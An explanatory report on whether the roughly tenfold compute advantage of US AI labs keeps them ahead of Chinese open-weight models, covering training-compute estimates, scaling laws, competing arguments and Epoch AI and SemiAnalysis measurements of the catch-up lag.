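# Do Compute and Data Advantages Keep US Labs Ahead of Chinese Open-Weight Language Models?

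## Open-weight models, training compute and scaling laws

The leading American developers of large language models have roughly ten times the computing power of their Chinese rivals. Yet the best models that anyone can download, most of them now Chinese, trailed the American leaders by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a page kept by the research group Epoch AI.

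The combination is odd because the most reliable way to build a better model has been to use more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as the main lesson of the past decade and calls a tenfold shortfall a huge handicap. How odd the combination is depends on what the "ten times" measures and how quickly a model improves as its developer uses more computing power.

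### Open weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the predictions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface.

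Many writers call such models "open source", but in AI the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. The training data and code can stay private, and usually do. The American chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models, is an exception. People who download a model may also be unable to run it. The largest open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, according to 问舟's report for the Chinese technology site ITHome, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). No single home computer with a consumer graphics card can realistically run it.

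Open weights make it easier to compare the training compute of Chinese and American models, because they reveal a model's size, which is a starting point for estimating the compute used to train it. The leading American labs no longer disclose the size of their flagship models, so anyone estimating their training compute often has to guess it.

The categories "Chinese" and "open-weight" overlap heavily but not completely. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its flagship Doubao models closed, and Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, dropped its commitment to closed models, citing the example of its competitor DeepSeek. In the United States, Meta was the main champion of open weights for years before it began to back away. Newer American companies have partly taken over that role. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open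 artifacts (#25)*, call Beam, from the startup Reflection, the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model available. The gap between American and Chinese models is therefore distinct from the gap between closed and open models. The two gaps are similar at present because the best open models come from China, but if one or two companies changed their release policies, the gap between closed and open models could change while the gap between the countries stayed the same.

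### Training compute and compute access

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that go into training one model. A simple rule gives a good first estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

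Qwen2.5-72B is an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives its training data as 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.8 × 10²⁴ training operations (6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion). Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for its rival, OpenAI's o1. The difference between these two models would be tenfold, but Epoch AI describes the o1 figure as speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on the earlier GPT-4o and added little computing.

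Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so only some of the parameters are active for any given token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion, or roughly 1 in 27, are active. Training it on each token takes about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much computation went into training it.

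The rule also omits some computation, so for a recent model it is better read as a lower bound. Kaplan and colleagues ignored the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which was reasonable for passages of 1,024 tokens but is less so for models that accept a million. 6ND also counts only the text a model first learns to predict, so it misses post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes computation too.

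Compute access means all the AI computing power a lab can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. Labs use it for experiments, final training runs, and serving users. Epoch AI reports that experiments take the largest share of spending, both at the leading American labs and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Experiments need that much compute because an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, and labs can only find out by testing it at scale.

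A single model therefore may not show the full extent of a lab's compute shortage. Suppose a rich lab spends a tenth of its compute on a final run, and a lab with a tenth as much compute spends a third of what it has. The poorer lab's run is then a third the size of the richer one's, but the poorer lab can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, compares this to manufacturing. A company with fewer production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build as many products or try out as many new ones. A single strong Chinese release is thus weak evidence that compute access no longer matters. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, puts US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's, but this ratio compares countries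 and does not directly measure the gap between any two labs.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its training compute, size and data. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is calculated on text the model has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

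Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

The constant C₀ depends on the data and on how the text is split into tokens. The formula assumes a sensible model size and enough data. Dividing the loss at 10C by the loss at C cancels the constant and leaves 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.0 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. An 11% cut lowers the loss to 1.78 and the number of tokens to 5.9.

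Loss falls predictably but very slowly as training compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same proportion, a pattern that held across eight orders of magnitude. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. A lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute and the same methods would end up with a loss about 12% higher. The formula predicts only loss, so it doesn't establish whether this seemingly modest gap would also be modest in practical use.

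Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on bigger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) corrected this advice, showing that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026). Epoch AI finds that recent open-weight models train on about 20 times more data per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio suggests. Developers accept less efficient training in exchange for a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

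Scaling laws alone cannot settle who leads, partly because they predict loss rather than usefulness. Loss is averaged over every token, including trivial ones, and has no fixed relationship to the ability to repair a program or check a proof. Post-training can improve such abilities a great deal without a new base model. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training its earlier Kimi K3, and 问舟 reports that its score on Agent Arena, a ranking based on people's real working sessions with AI agents, rose from 0.9% above the average model to 5.1% above. The electronics company Xiaomi also reused the base of its previous version for MiMo-V2.6-Pro but put far more resources into reinforcement learning, and in October 2026 it had the top open model in the ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Brand and Lambert note.

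The scaling law also assumes a fixed recipe. Kaplan and colleagues varied scale but kept to one kind of network and one collection of text. A lab that finds a better design or cleaner data moves to a lower curve and needs less compute for the same loss. This is usually called better compute efficiency. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Moonshot says it raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent for Kimi K3 despite constrained hardware. The claimed gain is of a kind that a curve fitted to one recipe cannot predict. A scaling law predicts well what one lab would get from more compute, but ranking two labs with different recipes is harder.

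### The developers and their models since GPT-4

Eleven developers come up repeatedly in the debate.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Weights of its flagships |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT, o1, o3 | Closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini | Closed |
| Meta | US | Llama | Open up to Llama 4, unsettled since |
| xAI | US | Grok | Closed at release |
| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Open |
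| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mixed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Open |
| MiniMax | China | M series | Mostly open |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Closed |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for more than a year the frontier, meaning the highest capability any released model had reached, stayed near its level. The first open challengers were Western, starting with Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, which was well below even OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, passed GPT-3.5 a year later. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was the first open model to match GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024, in tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

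OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reasoned at length before answering and did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and science. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and an updated R1 caught up with o1-preview in May. By then, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had surpassed o1-preview. Meta's Llama 4, released that spring, performed below expectations, and Chinese labs took the lead among open models.

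The next shift was to agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. Cloutier and colleagues date this shift from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, soon followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On their tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 in June. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Xinhua reports that Artificial Analysis then ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba had just previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights.

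In September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model with 552 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). It issued an improved version in October. As of 29 October, its next generation, V5, had appeared only as names in the company's public code (TechNode, *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository*, 2026). Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released its weights on 5 November.

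The American flagship models that week included Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at the command line, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On Agent Arena, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall.

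## Three views of what the compute advantage buys

People interpret the short American lead in three main ways. Some think compute decides who leads and Chinese labs stay close by copying. Others think compute gives labs a head start but followers soon catch up. Still others doubt that the lead matters much, because cheaper models are good enough for most work. These positions overlap, and many of the people who argue for them have a financial or policy stake in the answer.

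### Compute decides who leads

Anson Ho of Epoch AI set out most of this argument in April 2026. In outline:

1. More compute yields more capable models. It pays for larger training runs and for the experiments that turn up better methods.
2. The leading US labs have about ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.
3. A lab can offset a shortage of compute with better methods, but only if those methods help it much more than they help its richer rivals.
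4. Most better methods help both sides about equally. Training on the leaders' models does favour followers, but it probably saves less than a factor of ten.
5. Therefore the labs with the most compute will hold the frontier for as long as the gap in compute lasts.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a Chinese lab finds and publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, the US labs adopt it too. Every lab then gets twice as much from its chips, and the tenfold gap remains. Ho concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency is "probably not enough" to make up for a tenfold shortfall. He calls his evidence limited and does not rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn the conclusion. Epoch AI is a nonprofit and does not sell a model of its own.

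Ho also guesses that the compute gap has stayed about the same over the years, and that this is why the capability gap has too. If every lab's compute grows by a similar factor each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level after a fixed delay. This delay is shorter when compute grows faster, so a tenfold gap need not mean a lag of many years.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) takes a bolder view. It argues that talent, data and algorithms all matter but are no use without enough compute. It adds that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". More chips let a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, and as AI models do more of the research, better models help to build their successors. Anthropic's case depends on this last step, which Ho treats as a wildcard for the next few years.

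The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls on AI chips and stopped Chinese labs from training on American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. If a US lab then released a model that was as large an advance as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, China would have nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly as they are now. So on Anthropic's account, a large lead in chips can produce a lead in models of anywhere from a few months to two years, depending on how much access Chinese labs have to American chips and models.

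According to Anthropic, Chinese labs obtain American chips that export controls should deny them, through smuggling and through data centres abroad. They also practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they have more chips than the official picture suggests, the compute gap is smaller than it looks, and believers in the compute advantage would expect a short lag. But if they copy through distillation, a lab with little compute does come close to a lab with a lot, and those believers can argue only that copying never puts the copier ahead.

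This view could become impossible to refute, because its supporters could take a long lag as evidence that compute matters and a short one as evidence only that the leaks matter. Testing it requires estimates of how many chips got past export controls and how much copying adds to the Chinese models' performance. It would be better to get these estimates from someone other than Anthropic, because the company openly supports tighter export controls and action against distillation, and it sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

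### The testimony of Chinese lab leaders

Leaders of Chinese labs mostly agree that a lack of compute holds them back. At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US compute may exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. He was equally concerned with how labs use their compute. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he says OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while his side uses most of its own to meet existing commitments.

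If Lin is right, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. For example, if a US lab uses half its compute for research, and a Chinese lab has a tenth as much compute and uses a tenth of it for research, the US lab has fifty times as much research compute. But Lin's account can't be true of every Chinese lab, since experiments take the largest share of spending at MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

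According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), speakers at the summit also put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, and one thought even this might be too optimistic. A news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S*, attributes the figure to Lin.

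Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, told the same audience that China's open releases might make people think it had overtaken America, when "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that most American models are closed, and according to eWeek, he added that US labs have many unreleased models. This is a good reason to think the gap is larger than it looks, but a weaker reason to think it is growing, because US labs would then have to be holding back more than they used to. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that other speakers shared his warning about the gap.

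In an older remark, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Washington think tank IFP, which wants tighter export controls, quotes this as proof that the bans work.

In July 2026 a transcript of a long meeting between Liang and investors spread through Chinese chat groups. Its reliability is uncertain. The business site 虎嗅网 published the full text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which dates the meeting to 20 May. The site warns that software transcribed the recording and an AI tidied the result, that names and numbers may be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, write that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), had not verified the transcript. It reported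 that DeepSeek delayed signing agreements with new investors partly because online accounts of Liang's comments had frustrated him, which suggests that the meeting at least took place.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to meeting minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. 虎嗅网's summary puts DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, an order of magnitude below the leading American level. Liang attributes even the difference in talent to compute, because researchers with fewer chips can try fewer experiments. A digest of highlights, 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute.

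These men had reasons to stress the shortage. Labs that say they lack chips may get more of them, and Liang was talking to investors who could pay for more. But founders also have reasons to claim that their models are as good as anyone's. Tang told a large audience that his were not, just after his company had gone public, which makes his testimony more credible than most.

### Compute buys a head start

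Liang can be called as a witness for the other side too. He believes in scaling and says that DeepSeek's models are no larger only because its compute does not allow it, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). But he also hopes to cut the lag to six months, or even three, with a fraction of America's compute. The argument that this is possible goes roughly like this:

1. Once one lab has shown that something works, others can reproduce it for much less than it cost to discover.
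2. Knowledge of what works spreads quickly, through papers, open weights and researchers who change jobs.
3. Labs that are short of compute have to look for cheaper methods, and they find them.
4. Each further step up in scale costs more and yields less, so the leaders cannot easily run away.
5. Therefore a lab with more compute reaches each new level first, and others follow soon after with much less.

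Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and is now at Tencent, argued for premise 1 at the AGI-Next summit. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is very hard, but that once someone has proved something can be done, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months. Yao was the summit's optimist and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, but he also thought too few people in China were willing to work on unproven ideas.

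Luong (2026) makes the fullest case for premise 2 in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of economic ties with China. Chinese labs publish their models and refine each other's, which spares them much of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek, for example, built a small reasoning model on top of Alibaba's Qwen and claims that it outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) likewise describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate way to offset a compute deficit, which leading Chinese founders think puts the country about two years behind. Just Security argues that chip controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads once open releases have spread the innovations around the world.

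American labs can read Chinese papers and download Chinese weights, while they publish less and less of their own best work. If ideas spread only through open publication, American labs would gain more than Chinese ones. Openness helps Chinese labs do more together than any could alone. But to close the gap with the United States, they also need ideas to get out of the closed American labs, through people, rumours of what worked, or the models themselves.

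Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made Premise 3 central to his testimony to a House committee in April. He said that American labs also work on efficiency, but that it is a much more central part of research for Chinese labs, "largely out of necessity". One of his examples is quantization, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers so that the model needs less memory and computation. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to work with four-bit numbers. Another example is a method from DeepSeek that reduces the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which Z.ai then adopted.

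Lin made a similar point in Beijing, saying that rich labs seem to waste chips on training runs that prove useless, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. He thought this was not very likely to lead to real innovation.

The committee had titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan agreed that distillation was serious and that the government should prevent it, but he argued that it can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He has no obvious commercial stake in this. He advised keeping the export controls but putting most of the effort elsewhere, for instance into energy and open models.

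The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for one kind of programming, a first for a Chinese model. Chan argued in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that such a narrow gap is much harder to explain by distillation alone. That inference holds only if distillation leaves a model well short of the one it copies, because otherwise copying would also produce a narrow gap.

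Premise 4 seems the weakest. Luong points to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which OpenAI described as its largest model and the last to rely mainly on scaling up pretraining. But the scaling law already includes diminishing returns, which slow the leader and the follower alike. A follower using the same methods still needs ten times the compute to catch up. Reasoning models also still need a great deal of compute for reinforcement learning.

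Even at its strongest, this argument doesn't put a Chinese lab in front, because it depends on having a leader to follow. Chan and Luong both accept that American models lead, as do Ho and Anthropic. The two sides disagree about what would happen if the compute gap doubled or if copying stopped. Anthropic expects the lag to grow to a year or two. Someone who thinks that ideas spread anyway, and that scarcity makes labs more efficient, should expect a much smaller change.

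### The frontier is not the contest

The remaining argument accepts the American lead and asks what it is good for.

1. American models are the most capable and may well remain so.
2. Most of the work that people give to AI does not need the most capable model.
3. For that work, buyers care about cost and control, and Chinese open-weight models offer both.
4. Wide use brings further advantages, such as data from real tasks and influence over technical standards.
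5. Therefore a country can lead in capability and still lose the competition that matters.

Williams (2026) writes in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, for the think tank CSIS, that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Wu (2026) writes in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* that the answer to the title's question "may be beside the point". Osaji (2026) thinks that Beijing has understood this and Washington has not, in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*.

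The evidence is mostly commercial. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that when Kimi K3 came out, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of the maker of Lindy, an AI assistant, which announced a move from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Luong cites a paper by Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of an agent's subtasks at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

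Some of these figures are weak evidence. Ho notes that OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market because most Claude users don't access Claude through it. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the price, but he doesn't say how that percentage could be measured.

Companies on both sides of this debate have a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and is betting that customizable models will increase demand. Microsoft, which rents out computers on which customers can run open models, argued in an August open letter that an open ecosystem will matter more than any one frontier model (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations that, as Axios points out, depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

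Premise 2 is probably true of routine work such as summarising documents. It is doubtful where the best model competes directly with the second best, most clearly in computer security. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with a model like that could find holes that a defender's cheaper model had missed. People also give AI different work as the models improve, so a model that is good enough for this year's tasks may not be good enough for next year's.

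Anthropic concedes part of the argument. It lists adoption at home and distribution abroad among the fronts of the competition, and it warns that China could make up for less capable models by using them faster and more widely, but it still ranks capability first. Ho also thinks that capability matters a great deal as AI becomes more powerful, but accepts that the labs may not all be pursuing the same goal.

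The good-enough argument adds little on whether compute keeps US labs ahead in capability, because its first premise is that they are ahead. However, American labs count on high prices to repay the cost of their data centres, and Chan thinks cheap Chinese models are starting to threaten that bet. If customers leave, the labs will find it harder to pay for the next round of compute, and the compute gap may shrink, which could affect their lead in capability.

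Data could also help Chinese labs compete. Luong expects China's factories to produce data that American labs cannot easily match, and gives the example of a plant in Guangdong where AI trained on camera data improved quality inspection and cut equipment repair rates by 20%. Such data helps a model that inspects products, but it is much less clear whether it helps a general language model write software or prove theorems.

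### Where the views part

Whether compute decides who leads or only gives a head start is largely a factual question. Each side would expect different answers to the following questions.

| Question | If compute decides who leads | If compute buys only a head start |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind are the best Chinese open-weight models? | The lag is steady or growing | The lag is short and tends to shrink |
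| How much more compute do US labs have, and what lag should that cause by itself? | About the lag that we see | A much longer lag than we see |
| How well does compute predict which developer has the better model? | Well | Loosely |
| Why did some labs with a great deal of compute fail to lead? | They used it badly, and such cases are rare | Methods and people matter more than compute |
| Can better methods make up for less compute? | No, because rich labs gain as much from them | Largely, because poor labs work harder at them |
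| What data advantages do labs have? | Rich labs can buy or generate more good data | Rivals soon obtain data that is nearly as good |
| How much do Chinese labs gain from distillation? | So much that blocking it would lengthen the lag | Only part of their progress |
| Will the compute advantage grow in effect as AI takes over AI research? | Yes, it compounds | No, because followers get the benefits soon after |

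## How far behind Chinese open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from just over one month to about ten, and estimates for a single model can vary almost as much. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was two months behind the frontier on one popular index and eight months behind by the US government's measure. The estimates differ mostly because people use different tests and define catching up differently.

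### Measuring a lag

Headlines nearly always give the backward lag, which is the time since the frontier was at the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward lag, the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's frontier, matters more for planning, but it is a forecast. The two can differ a lot when the frontier has just jumped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July, but projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until eleven months after its April release.

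Even a backward lag needs a rule for which American model to count from, because labs release models only occasionally and the frontier rises in steps. A Chinese model's capability usually falls between those of two American models, and counting from the weaker, earlier one gives a longer lag than counting from the stronger one. The alternative is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This depends less on exact release dates, but if a Chinese lab departed from its trend, the line would take several releases to show it.

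The lag also depends on the measurement date. A backward lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model comes out, then grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than lags averaged over all days.

All this assumes a common scale of capability, and no single benchmark can supply one for long. The tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy now, and the models of 2023 would score close to zero on today's. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exam together. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score is

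1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers at once to a large table of results, which covers more than 45 benchmarks according to its *Kimi K2* page. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

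The units are arbitrary, and OpenAI's GPT-5 has a score of 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5 should get 50%, and a model with a score of 158 should get 69%.

When one score covers every ability, a model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a middling score that describes neither ability well. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The top of that interval almost reaches the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the best American model on the index that month.

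A gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the US frontier starts at 100 and gains one point a month for a year, then two points a month, and Chinese labs reach each level six months later. The gap would grow from 6 points at the end of the first year to 12 points six months later.

| Month | US frontier | Chinese frontier | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
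| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 118 | 109 | 9 | 6 |
| 24 | 136 | 124 | 12 | 6 |

Between months 12 and 24, the gap in points doubles, while the Chinese labs' lag in months stays the same. Someone who picks the Chinese model therefore gives up more points in month 24 than in month 12. But the lag in months is the relevant measure for the argument that a shortage of compute causes a fixed delay.

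### Epoch AI's two series

According to the ECI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal.

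The fourteen months are the time between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. An open Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July scored 145.3, just short of o3's 146.8, and the Chinese models of the following months did no better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had meanwhile reached 154.

Epoch AI's other series compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months), with an average gap of seven points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the first average covers almost three years and the second only five months,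 and the later estimate falls well within the earlier interval.

The open-closed series shows a lag of three or four months, compared with seven in the US-China series, partly because of Meta. Its open model Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the summer of 2024, closing the gap between open and closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Llama counts as American in the US-China series, so it doesn't shorten the Chinese lag there.

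Another difference is that the US-China series averages over days, while the October calculation averaged over levels of capability. A long wait, such as the one for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, therefore weighs heavily in the US-China series.

The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up matters at least as much. In the 2026 calculation, Epoch AI randomly resamples its set of benchmark scores many times and refits the index each time. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up, which favors the open model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier in November 2025, scored 153.5 on the same version of the index. By these scores alone, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, but under the 5% rule a model that far behind can still count as having caught up.

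The often-quoted lag of four months is a generous estimate. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six. That is close to the seven months in the US-China series, so much of the difference between the two series comes from how they define the lag.

### Three eras of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think it is a mistake to measure the whole history on one scale, because developers work on each benchmark until every good model does well and it stops being informative. They divide the history into three eras and choose benchmarks for each, most of which they ran themselves. For each era, they set the best result to 100, score the other models relative to it, and average the benchmarks with equal weights.

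| Era | What the tests cover | First closed model of the era | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School mathematics, short programs, trivia, multiple choice | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 20 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Competition mathematics, expert questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents, since late 2025 | Command-line work, web research, banking tasks, software engineering | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

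(The 20 months run from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, to July 2024.)

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a composite score of 75.7, while Llama 2, the first serious open challenger, had 39.9. Llama 3.1 later reached 86. The gap was much smaller at the start of the reasoning era, when DeepSeek's original R1 was 12.1 points behind o1-preview. The May 2025 version of R1 closed that gap with a score of 78. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3, passing Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 scored 72.4, passing GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2 came out.

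Such a regular law rests on only three data points, and other results in the same study fit it badly. DeepSeek V3 took only seven months to match GPT-4o, the last frontier model of the first era, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. The lag for GPT-5.2, released about a year and a half after GPT-4o, is six months.

The 8.5-month lag for the reasoning era also depends on which tests are used. In Epoch AI's tables from late 2025, the original R1 scores about 139 and o1-preview about 135, so R1 had caught up by its release in January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. By that measure, the lag did not shrink in the agent era. It seems safer to say that the lag fell steeply between 2023 and the end of 2024 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. People who expect the lag to keep shrinking and people who expect it to hold steady can both find support in this history.

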